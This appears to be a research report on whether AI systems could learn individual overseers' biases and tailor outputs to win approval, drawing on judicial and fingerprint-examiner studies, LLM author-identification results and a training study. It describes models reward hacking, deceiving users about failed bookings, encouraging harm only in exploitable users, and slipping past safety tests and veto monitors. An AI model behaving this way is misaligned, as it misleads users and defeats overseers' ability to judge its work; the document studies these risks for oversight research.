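# Protecting human overseers from AI outputs tailored to their individual biases

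## How people oversee AI systems and how individual overseers err

An overseer of an AI system is anyone whose judgement decides whether an output is accepted, sent back for correction, or rewarded in training. Examples include a programmer who accepts or rejects code from a language model and a contractor paid to pick the better of two chatbot answers. Overseers make different mistakes, so one may skim the mathematics while another trusts anything with references. A capable system might learn what a particular overseer tends to miss and tailor its outputs to that person, who would then approve the work whether or not it was good. Much of the useful evidence comes from forensic laboratories, which have long dealt with a related problem, the errors of individual examiners (the scientists who compare fingerprints, bullets and similar items).

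### How human judgement enters an AI system

The classic way for people to oversee an AI system is reinforcement learning from human feedback. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) describes it in three steps. People compare or rate a model's outputs. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to imitate those ratings. They then train the original model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. Casper and colleagues write a piece of feedback as $y = f(H, x, \epsilon)$, where $x$ is the output, $H$ is the human who judges it and $\epsilon$ is random noise. The rating therefore depends on who $H$ is as well as on how good $x$ is.

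In 2023 this was the main method for the final stage of training large chatbots. The grader, meaning the person or program that does the scoring, is now often a program, sometimes another language model. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) still uses human ratings as the benchmark for checking a model that grades. People also approve actions outside training. According to *Cognitive Science*, part of the research agenda of the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), any costly action that follows from an automated safety filter will eventually need a person to confirm it.

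Human oversight works best when judging an output is easier than producing it. It gets harder when the system knows more than the judge, because the reward model learns from human approval rather than actual quality, and a model can gain from any gap between the two. Casper and colleagues describe a 2020 case in which people rated a simulated robotic hand from flat images. The hand learned to move into the viewer's line of sight instead of towards the object, because the raters could not tell the difference. They also cite an experiment in which people checking machine-written summaries missed more than half of the critical errors, even with no time limit. Current systems are much more capable, which does not make their outputs easier to check. Judges often cannot tell whether a long program will run just by reading it. AISI's later report, *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*,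 draws on interviews with 25 experts and a literature review, and concludes that current oversight rests on foundations that are likely to erode.

Scalable oversight refers to methods that let people reliably judge the work of systems that know more than they do. These methods usually break a hard question into easier ones that a person can still answer. In debate, for example, two AI systems argue opposite sides, and a human judge only has to decide which made the better case. Debate has weaknesses, such as debaters winning through ambiguity, but it still relies on a person's verdict, which is the important point for this report.

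AISI calls the general problem "systematic human error". It considers a model that is more expert than its human raters and is trained on their judgements, in cases where someone could in theory establish the quality of its outputs. The raters may push the model in a wrong direction because of "idiosyncratic priors", limited attention, cognitive biases, reasoning flaws or moral blind spots. Most of these could affect all raters in the same way, and only idiosyncratic priors are clearly specific to one person. AISI proposes several lines of research, including weighting ratings by the rater's confidence and pooling several raters, but neither of these addresses outputs that adapt to the particular rater.

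### Shared bias, individual bias and occasion noise

Suppose three people review the same program. All three overrate it because the accompanying explanation sounds confident. This is a shared bias, an error that most overseers make in the same direction. For years, one of them has failed to look closely at how programs handle dates. This is an individual bias, a stable error beyond what the group shares. Another reviewer, tired on Wednesday, misses a bug they would have caught on Tuesday. This is occasion noise, variation in one person's judgement of the same thing from one time to another.

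Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein's 2021 book *Noise* gives a way to add up such errors. As *Precision in the Face of Noise* (Wahid, Fuller and Fuentes, 2024) summarises it, the average squared error of a set of judgements equals bias squared plus noise squared. Noise divides into level noise (some judges are harsher than others overall) and pattern noise (judges react differently to particular cases). Pattern noise includes occasion noise, but the book's fuller breakdown counts occasion noise separately, which gives four components (Hai-Jew, 2023, *Book review*).

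The algebra is short. Write the error of judge $j$ on case $i$ at time $t$ as

$e_{ijt} = b + l_j + p_{ij} + o_{ijt}$

where $b$ is the average error of everyone, $l_j$ is how far judge $j$ sits above or below the group in general, $p_{ij}$ is that judge's own lasting reaction to that case, and $o_{ijt}$ is the passing remainder. Each of the last three terms averages out to zero by construction. When the whole expression is squared and averaged, the cross-products therefore vanish, and what remains is

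mean squared error = bias² + level noise² + stable pattern noise² + occasion noise².

In the vocabulary of oversight, $b$ is shared bias, $l_j$ and $p_{ij}$ together make up individual bias, and $o_{ijt}$ is occasion noise. (An error that nearly everyone makes on one type of output, such as overrating confident prose, is shared as well; $b$ then has to vary from case to case.)

In *Sentence Decisionmaking*, a study the book draws on, Clancy, Bartolomeo and colleagues (1981) gave US federal judges sixteen invented cases of bank robbery or fraud and asked what sentence each offender should serve. The analysis covers 208 judges, and therefore 3,328 sentences, with an average prison term of seven years. Differences in the judges' overall severity contributed a sum of squares of 23,916, and their differing reactions to particular cases contributed 37,985. Dividing each by 3,328 gives variances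 of about 7.2 and 11.4 squared years. Their square roots are the level noise, 2.7 years, and the pattern noise, 3.4 years. The two variances add up to 18.6, and the square root of that sum gives a total noise of 4.3 years.

Bias can't be measured here, because nobody knows the correct sentence for an invented robber. Hai-Jew quotes the book's warning that the error equation does not apply to evaluative judgements for this reason. Purely to illustrate the arithmetic, suppose the correct average had been five years. The bias would then be two years, its square four, and the total squared error 22.6, of which noise would make up more than four fifths.

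Next Big Idea Club's *Noise*, a popular summary of the book, gives the difference between two randomly chosen judges as 3.5 years. The 1981 table implies a difference closer to five years if prison sentences follow a bell curve, which they may well not. Both figures are large compared with the average sentence of seven years.

The judges in the 1981 study disagreed in systematic ways. Each judge saw each case once, in a single interview, so the study has no direct measure of occasion noise, but it does allow an indirect estimate. If the judges had only varied at random from case to case, that variation would have spread about evenly over the fifteen independent comparisons that sixteen cases allow. The variance left over after the main patterns suggests that random variation would account for a little more than one per cent of the total variance for each comparison. The judges' differing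 attitudes to robbery as against fraud accounted for 11.7 per cent, and their differing attitudes to a criminal record for 4.8 per cent. Their differences over age or pleading guilty were no bigger than random variation would produce. Clancy and colleagues therefore attribute the disparities to "patterned differences" between judges. A judge who was in a foul mood for the whole interview would still have looked like a severe judge, and the cases were hypothetical, so the exact sizes deserve some caution.

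The word "noise" is misleading here because the variation need not be random. Kahneman told an interviewer in *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’* (Nesterak) that the noise he mainly cares about is differences between individuals. An organisation looking at all its judges together sees scatter, even though each judge may be following a fixed rule. *Assessing judges' use and awareness of cognitive heuristic decision-making* reports Gilhooly and Sleeman's point that two judges who each follow a different deterministic rule produce noise without any randomness.

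The labels that people produce for AI show similar scatter. *A noise audit of human-labeled benchmarks for machine commonsense reasoning* found non-trivial noise in two sets of human answers used to test language models, enough to change the models' measured performance. Tailoring outputs to a labeller depends on how much of that noise would persist in the same labeller a month later, which is a separate question from how much noise there is.

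### Only stable errors can be learned

A system can predict an overseer's next verdict only from the past. Shared bias, the overseer's general leniency and their lasting reactions to certain kinds of work all persist, so they can be predicted this way. The rest of the error is momentary and by definition averages zero for that person and that output, so no record of earlier verdicts, however long, helps to predict it. In *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error*, Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein illustrate how bias aids prediction with a team at a shooting arcade whose shots all land off target in the same place. One would bet on the next shot landing there too.

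If a passing error has a visible cause, it belongs with the stable errors, because a system can predict it. For example, if an overseer approves work too readily late on Fridays, a system with access to the time can predict when that will happen. A system can also exploit pure occasion noise by resubmitting the same bad work until the overseer approves it. This requires no knowledge of the overseer, and a limit on resubmission deals with it.

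In *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners*, Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2012) directly measured how much of an expert's error is stable. They had already given 169 examiners roughly 100 pairs of fingerprints each, with one print in each pair of the kind that people leave at crime scenes. Seven months later, 72 of those examiners judged 25 of their earlier pairs again, without being told that they had seen them before. The researchers knew the right answers and deliberately included pairs that the examiner had got wrong.

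The retest included 226 false negatives, in which an examiner had declared that two prints from the same finger came from different fingers. Examiners repeated 68 of these errors, or 30 per cent. Ulery and colleagues estimated that a different examiner would make the same error on the same pair 19 per cent of the time. Across all pairs from the same finger, this group's false negative rate was 8.8 per cent.

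Those three rates correspond fairly closely to the three kinds of error. A pair that fooled one examiner was about twice as likely as an average pair to fool another, which is shared bias, since something in the images misleads people. It was more likely still to fool the same examiner twice, and the extra eleven percentage points come from the individual examiner. The 70 per cent of errors that went away on a second look were occasion noise, or something close to it. Ulery and colleagues also report that false negatives came disproportionately from examiners with high overall error rates. Much of the individual part was therefore probably a general readiness to rule out a match (level noise, in the book's terms), and only some of it was an idiosyncratic reaction to particular prints, though knowing about either would help an adversary.

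False positives, where an examiner matches prints from different fingers, are the errors that can lead to an innocent person's conviction. Examiners repeated none of the four that the researchers retested. Four cases are too few to show that such errors are flukes, and they rule out little except that examiners nearly always repeat them. If examiners repeated false positives 30 per cent of the time, as they did false negatives, the chance of seeing no repeats in four tries would be 0.7⁴, or 24 per cent. If the true rate were 50 per cent, the chance would still be about 6 per cent.

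The study is more encouraging for oversight than the 30 per cent figure alone suggests. Most of the disagreement between examiners arose on prints where individual examiners were also inconsistent, and much of it was about whether there was enough detail to decide at all. Examiners were also less consistent on harder comparisons, repeating 92 per cent of their identifications on those they had rated medium or easier and 69 per cent on the difficult ones. If overseers of very capable AI behave similarly, they will be least predictable on the work they find hardest. *Enriching Psychological Research by Exploring the Source and Nature of Noise* similarly holds that inconsistency typically limits human judgement more than cognitive bias does.

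However, some people err much more than others. *Accuracy of comparison decisions by forensic firearms examiners* reports that, in a test of 173 examiners, about four fifths made no false match or false exclusion on bullets, and a limited number made most of the errors. A single test cannot establish that the same people would err again, but this one is evidence against the assumption that everyone errs at the same rate. The statistical model in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* separates a rater's stable responses from rating error, but explicitly assumes that error rates are the same for all raters.

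Retesting examiners on fingerprints also cannot capture the effect of AI outputs tailored to an individual's weaknesses. Researchers in the 2012 study chose pairs that would challenge examiners in general, so an individual weakness mattered only when a pair happened to expose it. A system that had found the repeatable 30 per cent of errors could aim for them every time. The forensic figures therefore show that trained experts make stable individual errors, and they probably understate how often such errors would matter if a system targeted them.

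### What counts as tailoring

Tailoring means shaping an output to one overseer's individual biases so that approval rises without the output getting better. It has several neighbours.

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter people or agree with them. Because most people like agreement, a sycophantic model needs no information about a user beyond the opinion the user has just expressed. Tailoring depends on traits specific to the overseer and may not involve agreement at all. For example, output tailored to an overseer who distrusts flattery might open by objecting to something she said. Sycophancy and tailoring overlap when a system has learned that this overseer, unlike her colleagues, rewards agreement.

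General persuasion works on nearly everyone. Casper and colleagues note that models trained on human feedback can sound confident when they are wrong, which leads people to rate them more highly. Overseers share this bias, so replacing one with another would do little to fix the problem. Reward hacking is the broadest of these terms and covers any way of raising a score by exploiting a flaw in how it is produced, such as editing a test so that broken code passes. Tailoring is the special case in which the flaw is specific to one person's judgement.

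Legitimate adaptation is the hardest to tell apart from tailoring, because good writers also adapt to their readers. The test is whether the overseer also approves more wrong outputs. In a hypothetical example, a novice reads 100 correct and 100 incorrect answers in dense technical prose and approves 60 of the correct ones and 40 of the incorrect ones. The system then rewrites all the answers in plain language. If she now approves 85 correct answers and 25 incorrect ones, the plain language has helped her judge. If she approves 85 correct answers and 65 incorrect ones, she has become easier to please but no better at telling them apart. Both rewrites might look equally considerate. A simpler explanation becomes tailoring when it leaves out the step where she would have noticed the mistake.

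Suppose an overseer of code trusts tests, and a system puts the test results at the top of everything it sends him. If the tests exercise the code in question, a faulty program will tend to fail them, so the emphasis directs him to real evidence. If the tests barely touch the part that changed, the emphasis makes him more likely to approve good and bad programs alike. The tests may also be sound but unable to detect a security hole, and he never looks for one once they pass. In that case the emphasis looks harmless when measured on programs with ordinary bugs, but it counts as tailoring when measured on programs with security holes. Anyone who applies the criterion therefore has to measure the effect on wrong outputs of the kind this overseer is likely to miss.

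The criterion can also be too strict. For example, an overseer might mark down any answer with bullet points, right or wrong. If a system stops using bullet points, its wrong answers will get more approval and the criterion will flag it, even though the only change is that its answers now avoid an unreasonable penalty. It seems better to accept a few such false alarms than to let the system decide which of an overseer's habits are unreasonable.

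A rise in approval for wrong outputs shows that something is exploiting a bias, but not whether that bias is particular to one overseer or shared. Showing the same outputs to other overseers can help distinguish the two. If they are fooled just as often, the bias is shared. Outputs tailored to one overseer should fool that person more often than the others.

### The argument in four premises

The worry about tailoring comes down to an argument with four premises.

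1. Stable individual biases exist among overseers. The evidence from judges and fingerprint examiners supports this, though in the fingerprint retest most errors did not recur.
2. A system can learn them. It would need to acquire an overseer model, meaning anything, whether explicit or buried in its weights, that predicts how a particular overseer will judge.
3. Training disposes the system to use what it has learned. A system might be able to predict an overseer perfectly well and still have no tendency to write for her weaknesses.
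4. Using it works. Outputs shaped in this way must actually lead the overseer to approve wrong work that she would otherwise have caught.

If all four conditions hold, an overseer's approval is poor evidence that the work is good, and training on that approval makes the problem worse. Otherwise, individual biases still cause errors, but a system can't exploit them.

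## What a model can learn about the person judging it

The second premise is that a system can learn an overseer's individual biases. To do this, it has to distinguish that overseer from others and predict where their judgement goes wrong. Models released in 2026 are very good at recognising people who have written a lot online. Their results are more mixed when predicting what a particular person will think, and worst for the irrational choices and mistakes that tailoring would exploit.

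### Recognising the overseer

Sometimes the software gives the model the user's identity. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, tested whether models can name the writer of an unsigned text. In an early run through Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, the answer quoted the email address of the account holder, who had written the text. The researchers then ran nearly all their experiments through a connection that carries no account details.

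A name is useful to a model that already knows something about the person. Desai and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5.5 a Reddit username and the name of a forum, asked it for two comments in that user's style, and then asked the same model who had written them. It named the right user from at least one imitation for 45 per cent of the accounts that it rated as familiar and had also identified from real comments, and for none of the accounts that were neither familiar nor identified. A model can therefore learn little from the name of a contractor with no public writing, though a system could attach later observations to that name.

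Overseers who write comments also reveal things about themselves through their prose. Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) showed in *Beyond Memorization* that language models could infer personal attributes from ordinary text, and that anonymising the text did little to prevent it. The attributes included age, location and occupation (*Hidden Risks of Jev*, 2026).

Models have since gone from inferring a writer's attributes to naming the writer. In The Argument's *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*, the journalist Kelsey Piper describes giving Claude Opus 4.7 an unpublished 125-word passage, which it attributed to her. She had switched memory off, and a friend got the same result on his own computer. One reader who tried to repeat the test at first got other writers' names, most of which were in the preferences saved in the reader's account. After the reader deleted the list, the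 model kept answering "Kelsey Piper".

The largest test by Desai and colleagues resembles oversight because it used peer reviews, which are judgements of other people's work. One of the researchers had been a programme chair of ICML 2020, a machine learning conference, and had access to 15,136 anonymous reviews by 3,342 reviewers. Neither the reviews nor the reviewers' identities had ever been public. Given one review at a time, with no web access and no list of candidates, Claude Fable 5.2 named the right reviewer for 55 per cent of the reviews, GPT-6.1 Sol for 22 per cent and the open model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash for 5 per cent.

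On a sample of 2,000 reviews, giving Fable a list of 3,672 possible names raised its accuracy from 55 to 76 per cent. It could have scored at most 84 per cent, because some reviewers had kept their names off the list. A list of a company's overseers would usually be much shorter.

These results depend heavily on how much the person has published. Fable named none of the reviewers it rated as completely unfamiliar, and Piper's friends with little public writing also stayed anonymous. The length of the text matters too. On a smaller set of private reviews, Fable identified who wrote 68 per cent of the full reviews but only 31 per cent of the much shorter summaries that senior reviewers write, although just two people wrote all the summaries. A paid rater who clicks on the better of two answers leaves no prose to identify. Recognition from prose is therefore mainly a risk for well-known researchers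 who write detailed feedback.

However, a system doesn't need to know an overseer's name if it can tell that today's overseer is the same person as last week's. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, tested this kind of linking, for example by splitting one Reddit user's history into two periods and trying to match them. Their method used language models to extract identifying details from the posts, search for similar profiles, compare the best candidates and estimate its confidence in the match. At best, it found 68 per cent of the true matches with 90 per cent of its answers correct. On the harder task of linking people across film forums, it found 2.8 per cent of the true matches when 99 per cent of its answers had to be correct.

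Ratings can also identify people. Lermen and colleagues cite an earlier study that linked anonymous Netflix ratings to public IMDb profiles using only a few of each person's preferences. A long enough record of an overseer's ratings might therefore identify them even if they never write anything.

### Remembered feedback and training on ratings

Recognizing an overseer matters because it lets a model connect them to a record of what they approved before. Some systems keep that record openly. *Learning User Representations to Improve Simulation Fidelity* (2026) includes a prompt for having a model read one conversation and describe the user's stable habits, including how they respond to the assistant and give it feedback. The description is already a rough model of an overseer, and it is meant to leave out the topic so that it carries over to other conversations.

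*Tailored to you* (2026) studied a milder version, in which the model's instructions included summaries of a person's past conversations and barred it from speculating further about the person. The experiment therefore did not test what happens when a model acts on its own inferences.

A stored description may also be a poor guide to the person. *Reproducing Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations* (2026) examined how a recommendation model internally represents written profiles of its users. Profiles with similar wording clustered together, but the clusters were unrelated to the genres people reviewed most. A probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activity, identified people's main genre correctly 45 per cent of the time. Guessing "romance" for everyone would have been right 53 per cent of the time.

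Developers can also deliberately train a model on one person's ratings. In *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, Gârbacea (2026) argues that they should, because a model trained on everyone's averaged preferences suits almost nobody. The methods she surveys include a numerical summary of each user, a small set of extra weights for each user, and reward models with a component for each user. The last of these is an overseer model by design. Gârbacea lists psychological manipulation as a risk and thinks fixed safety limits can manage it.

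An overseer model can also form without anyone intending it. Suppose a reward model learns from ratings by several overseers, and let $x$ now stand for everything it sees, including the prompt as well as the output. If training minimises squared error, the best prediction is the expected rating:

$E[y \mid x] = \sum_h P(H = h \mid x)\, r_h(x)$

Here $r_h(x)$ is the rating that overseer $h$ would give on average, and $P(H = h \mid x)$ is the probability that $h$ is the one judging. If nothing in $x$ hints at who the judge is, the prediction is an average over the whole pool, which preserves shared bias but largely cancels individual biases. But if overseers write their own prompts in recognisable ways, the best prediction gives more weight to the ratings of the person who probably wrote the prompt.

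Two overseers might split the work equally, with one approving 90 per cent of answers that include references and the other approving 50 per cent. If the model can't tell who is judging, its best estimate of the chance that such an answer will be approved is 70 per cent. If the prompt's style suggests an 80 per cent chance that the first overseer is judging, the estimate rises to 82 per cent. Ordinary training rewards the model for picking up that clue, whether or not the developers know it is there.

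*Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (Geva, Goldberg and Berant, 2019) reports the same incentive in BERT, an early language model. The study used three datasets of language questions in which a few paid workers, called annotators, had written most of the examples. Telling the model which annotator had written each example raised its accuracy from 52.2 to 56.4 per cent on OpenBookQA, from 53.6 to 55.3 on CommonsenseQA (a gain that could be chance) and from 82.9 to 84.5 on MNLI. The model could also learn to recognise prolific annotators from their sentences alone. Its scores for the top five ranged from 0.76 to 0.91 out of 1 on CommonsenseQA, but stayed below 0.5 on MNLI, which had far more annotators.

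Geva and colleagues then tested the model on examples from annotators whose work was not in its training data. Its accuracy on OpenBookQA fell by as much as 23 percentage points. The new annotators might just have written harder questions, so the researchers moved a small share of one annotator's examples into the training set. Accuracy on that person's remaining examples rose by 10 to 20 points on two of the three datasets, which showed that the model had been relying partly on the habits of particular people.

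These annotators wrote questions and answers rather than rating a model's outputs, so the model learned how they wrote, not what they would overlook. Still, the experiment is good evidence that training picks up patterns specific to individuals when those patterns improve the score. The next section covers whether later training also changes how a model represents its graders.

Finding out whether a model has an internal picture of its overseer is harder than it first appeared. In 2024 Chen and colleagues trained probes on a Llama 2 chat model to predict a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status, and reached accuracies of 0.94 to 0.98. They took this as evidence that the model builds an internal picture of its user. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) predicted the same attributes from counts of words and letter sequences in the conversations, without a language model, and reached 0.91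 to 0.98. The probes might therefore have been picking up little more than vocabulary. The model could still have an internal picture of its user, and the result is only partly reassuring for oversight, because a system can treat overseers differently by reacting to their vocabulary even if it has no such picture.

### Predicting one person rather than a group

Knowing who the overseer is helps a system only if it can predict that person's verdicts. Models have some trouble predicting even how groups respond. *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior* (2026) notes that the best models score about 41 out of 100 on SimBench, a test built from 20 datasets of human responses. Individuals are generally harder to predict. *Mind the Gaps* (2026) observes that simulations tend to recover a population's typical view but flatten the differences within it. Its own system improves on earlier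 individual-level results, though only for one narrow population.

*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known attempt to simulate individuals. An AI interviewer spoke with 1,052 American adults for about two hours each. The participants also answered the General Social Survey, a long-running questionnaire on attitudes and life circumstances, twice, two weeks apart. A language model then read each interview and predicted that person's survey answers. The paper's original version reported that the model predicted participants' answers 85 per cent as accurately as participants reproduced their own answers two weeks later.

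That ratio overstates how well the simulations predict individuals. In the revised version of November 2026, which uses Claude Opus 5.5, people repeated their own answers 79.5 per cent of the time. Predicting the sample's most common answer for everyone was right 59.3 per cent of the time, which would score 75 per cent on the same relative scale without any knowledge of individuals. A fairer measure is how much of the gap between the accuracy of that prediction and people's own consistency each method closes. The last column below shows this share, calculated from the accuracies that Park and colleagues report.

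| Basis for the prediction | Accuracy | Share of the distance |
|---|---|---|
| Commonest answer for everyone | 59.3% | 0% |
| Demographics | 60.4% | 5% |
| Interview with 80% removed | 67.1% | 39% |
| Full interview | 69.4% | 50% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 67% |
| Smaller model trained on other people's answers, with interview and survey | 75.2% | 79% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

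By this measure, the simulations learned a good deal about individuals, and about 24 minutes of interview gave them most of what they learned from two hours. A conventional statistical model with no language model reached 72.6 per cent using demographics and survey answers, so a system with structured records of an overseer's past verdicts might not need a sophisticated method either.

A second large test was much less favourable. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) built simulations from people's answers to more than 500 questions, then compared them with the same people's responses in 19 new studies covering 164 outcomes. Simulations with all the personal data scored 0.748 for accuracy, against 0.746 for simulations with demographics alone and 0.734 for a model that knew nothing about the person. The average correlation between people and their simulations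 was about 0.20, so the simulations accounted for roughly 4 per cent of the variation between people. Newer models helped little, and the best correlation from any setup was 0.232.

The two studies tested different kinds of prediction. Park and colleagues mostly predicted answers to one questionnaire from other answers to the same questionnaire and from an interview on similar topics, after removing questions that overlapped. Peng and colleagues predicted responses to new situations, such as whether a person would share a particular article. Predicting the verdicts of an overseer who reviews the same kind of code every day is closer to the first task, since past verdicts resemble future ones. Records of people's behaviour may also predict what they do better than descriptions of them. *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior* cites a study in which a small model trained on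 shoppers' clicks predicted their next actions better than much larger models that were given only instructions.

However, both studies found that the simulations were poor at reproducing mistakes and irrational choices. Peng and colleagues' simulations tended to show perfect knowledge where the real people got facts wrong, and they missed some well-known irrational patterns of choice. Park and colleagues had participants play five economic games for real money. Interviews and surveys did not improve predictions of how they played, and no simulation built by prompting a model beat the simple average for each game. Yet people's own choices were highly consistent over two weeks, with a correlation of 0.90, which means the simulations largely missed stable individual differences that could have been learned.

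None of these studies tested whether a model could predict which errors a particular reviewer would overlook. The closest evidence suggests that current models would do this badly from a biography or an interview. It is unknown how well they would do it from hundreds of that reviewer's past verdicts, which is the case that matters for oversight.

### Lawyers already profile judges

Lawyers have long made such predictions about judges. A litigator who knows that a judge dislikes a certain argument will leave it out, and the sentencing study in the previous section suggests that judges really do differ. American companies sell data on individual judges. Lex Machina offers statistics on how they have ruled, and Context, from its parent company LexisNexis, picks out the passages and precedents that a given judge tends to cite, which a lawyer can quote back. Another company, Pre/Dicta, forecasts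 how a named judge will rule on a motion to dismiss, partly from the judge's background, and has advertised accuracy of about 85 per cent. It is hard to tell how much of that accuracy comes from information about the judge without knowing how often judges grant such motions in general.

France restricted the practice in 2019. Article 33 of its justice reform law of 23 March forbids reusing the identity data of magistrates and court registry staff with the purpose or effect of "evaluating, analysing, comparing or predicting" their actual or supposed professional practices. Offenders face up to five years in prison and a fine of €300,000. The Constitutional Council upheld the rule, reasoning that profiles of individual judges could expose them to pressure or lead litigants to choose courts strategically.

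The French rule still allows anyone to study how courts decide, provided they do not use judges' identities to profile them. The equivalent for AI oversight would be to let a system learn from verdicts without learning who gave them. The threat of prosecution can deter a company from building profiles, but it cannot directly prevent a system from forming a model of its overseer unnoticed during training.

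### One weakness may be enough

The obvious objection to the second premise is that predictions about individuals are still poor. A system that explains 4 per cent of the variation between people seems unlikely to fool any particular person.

But that figure is an average over many outcomes, and a system that tailors its work can choose which predictions to act on. Peng and colleagues' simulations reached a correlation of 0.555 on one outcome, a person's sense of lacking control. Author identification shows how much such selection can help. Claude Fable 5.2 named the right author of texts published online 27 per cent of the time overall. It reported confidence of 25 per cent or more for about a quarter of its answers, and 87 per cent of those were correct.

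A single weakness can also be fairly easy to detect. Suppose the reviewer who never looks closely at how programs handle dates misses 60 per cent of date errors, while a typical reviewer misses 30 per cent. A typical reviewer would miss six or more out of ten date errors about 5 per cent of the time, and twelve or more out of twenty about 0.5 per cent of the time. If the reviewer misses twelve out of twenty, the weakness is probably real.

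A system that did not know which weakness to look for would have a harder time. If it checked 100 possible weaknesses that the reviewer did not have, it would wrongly identify about five of them from ten cases of each. With twenty cases of each, it would wrongly identify about one in every two such searches. Rare errors also take longer to collect. If one program in fifty contains a date error, the system needs a thousand reviews to collect twenty cases. It must also recognise the errors the reviewer missed, since his approval alone does not reveal them, and this is most plausible when it knows more than he does. A system that could put date errors into its own work could collect the twenty cases much sooner.

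## Whether training leads models to play to a particular judge

The third premise of the argument is that training pushes a system to use what it has learned about an overseer. There is good evidence that training can teach a model to please whatever judges it, and some evidence that a model can do this only with people who are susceptible. There is much less evidence about individual human overseers.

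### Why approval selects for pleasing the judge

When a model is trained on approval, it produces varied answers, partly at random, and training makes the ones that scored well more likely. If glossing over a difficulty wins slightly more approval than admitting it, answers that gloss over difficulties will become more common. This can happen without any intent to deceive, and even if the model doesn't represent the fact that someone is judging it.

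*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), uses the term "proxy gap" for the difference between what developers want and what the grader scores. Early in training, a high score usually reflects good work. Stronger training pushes the model towards unusual answers that the grader was never built to assess, and for those answers a high score no longer reliably reflects good work.

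This gap can differ between overseers, and a little mathematics shows when training will exploit the difference. Let $c$ be everything the model sees before it answers, including any clue about who will judge, and let $a$ be the answer. In the standard method that Wang and colleagues describe, training maximises the average reward $r(c,a)$ minus a penalty, of strength $\beta$, for drifting away from the original model. The ideal solution to that problem is well known:

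$\pi(a \mid c) \propto \pi_0(a \mid c)\, e^{r(c,a)/\beta}$

Here $\pi_0$ is the original model's probability of giving the answer and $\pi$ is the trained model's. The solution applies separately to every $c$, so anything in $c$ that helps predict the judge can change the answer.

Suppose that overseers of every kind approve a frank answer 60 per cent of the time. The 2 per cent of overseers who are credulous approve a smoother answer, which leaves out a problem, 90 per cent of the time, and everyone else approves it 10 per cent of the time. If the prompt doesn't show who is judging, the smooth answer has an average approval rate of 11.6 per cent, and training removes it. If the prompt does show which overseers are credulous, the original model gave the smooth answer once in a thousand times, and $\beta$ is 0.05, the trained model will give it to credulous overseers about 29 per cent of the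 time and to the others almost never.

That 29 per cent does not depend on how rare credulous overseers are. In practice, their rarity affects learning only because the model has fewer examples to learn from. It also makes the problem harder to notice, since average approval across all overseers rises only from 60.0 to 60.2 per cent.

### Training on simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested whether this happens in an actual model. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chat model that had already been through safety training. The model talked to simulated users, whose reactions came from another language model (usually a copy of Llama-3-8B-Instruct). Each conversation received the equivalent of a thumbs up or a thumbs down. The researchers trained the model on these ratings,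 collected new conversations with the updated model, and repeated the process until user satisfaction stopped rising.

They built four environments, with 28 variants and about 128,000 different opening situations:

- In the therapy environment, a user described a temptation such as drug use or violence and rewarded replies that supported it. The model learned to encourage the behaviour and sometimes gave advice on how to carry it out.
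- In the booking environment, the model tried to book a ticket but its booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users disliked hearing about errors. The model learned to report that the booking had succeeded, to question whether the user should travel at all, or to carry on as if nothing had gone wrong.
- In the advice environment, a user was unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, for the first time. Users who went ahead had a good experience and rated the rest of the conversation more highly. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks.
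- In the political environment, the model inferred the user's opinion from the question and learned to agree strongly, however extreme the opinion was.

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. In the booking environment, the model exploited a weakness that all the users shared, since none of them could see the tool. The therapy environment allowed a closer test of tailoring, because real people surely differ in whether they reward encouragement to do something they will regret.

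For that test, Williams and colleagues divided the therapy users into exploitable users, who rewarded harmful encouragement, and others, who rewarded good advice. Background text implied that the exploitable users were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot and that the others were independent. Even when only 2 per cent of users were exploitable, the trained model encouraged harmful behaviour in them and behaved properly with everyone else. The effect showed little sign of weakening at smaller percentages. It also persisted when the background text no longer described the exploitable users as gullible, so the model could use other cues.

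The model had learned about a type of person, not a particular individual. It had learned that people who fit certain descriptions tend to approve of certain replies, much as a reward model can learn that a certain style of prompt goes with a lenient rater. In principle, a model could learn about a single overseer in the same way if her prompts or stored profile distinguished her from her colleagues, though she would supply far fewer verdicts than even a 2 per cent share of simulated users.

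### Remedies and tests that missed the problem

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. The first was to mix ordinary safety data into every round of training. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when safety data made up 75 per cent of the total.

The second was to have another model, GPT-4o-mini, veto harmful conversations before they entered the training data. They tried a general instruction to look for harm, a more detailed set of principles, a five-point scale with a strict cut-off, and a version that used vetoed conversations as examples of what to avoid. Vetoes often helped, but no version was clearly best. In the therapy and political environments, the veto model removed much of the blatant material, but the trained model still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline cases that got through. In the booking environment, the vetoes stopped the model from lying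 about whether bookings had succeeded, but it learned to talk users out of booking instead, which is harder to recognise as misconduct.

Standard safety tests, two of sycophancy and one of toxic language, did little to reveal the problem. Many of the harmful models scored about the same as the original, and the model trained with 2 per cent exploitable users was indistinguishable from it. Adding safety data improved the scores but did not fix the behaviour in the therapy environment. A test will miss selective misconduct if its questions lack the cue that triggers it.

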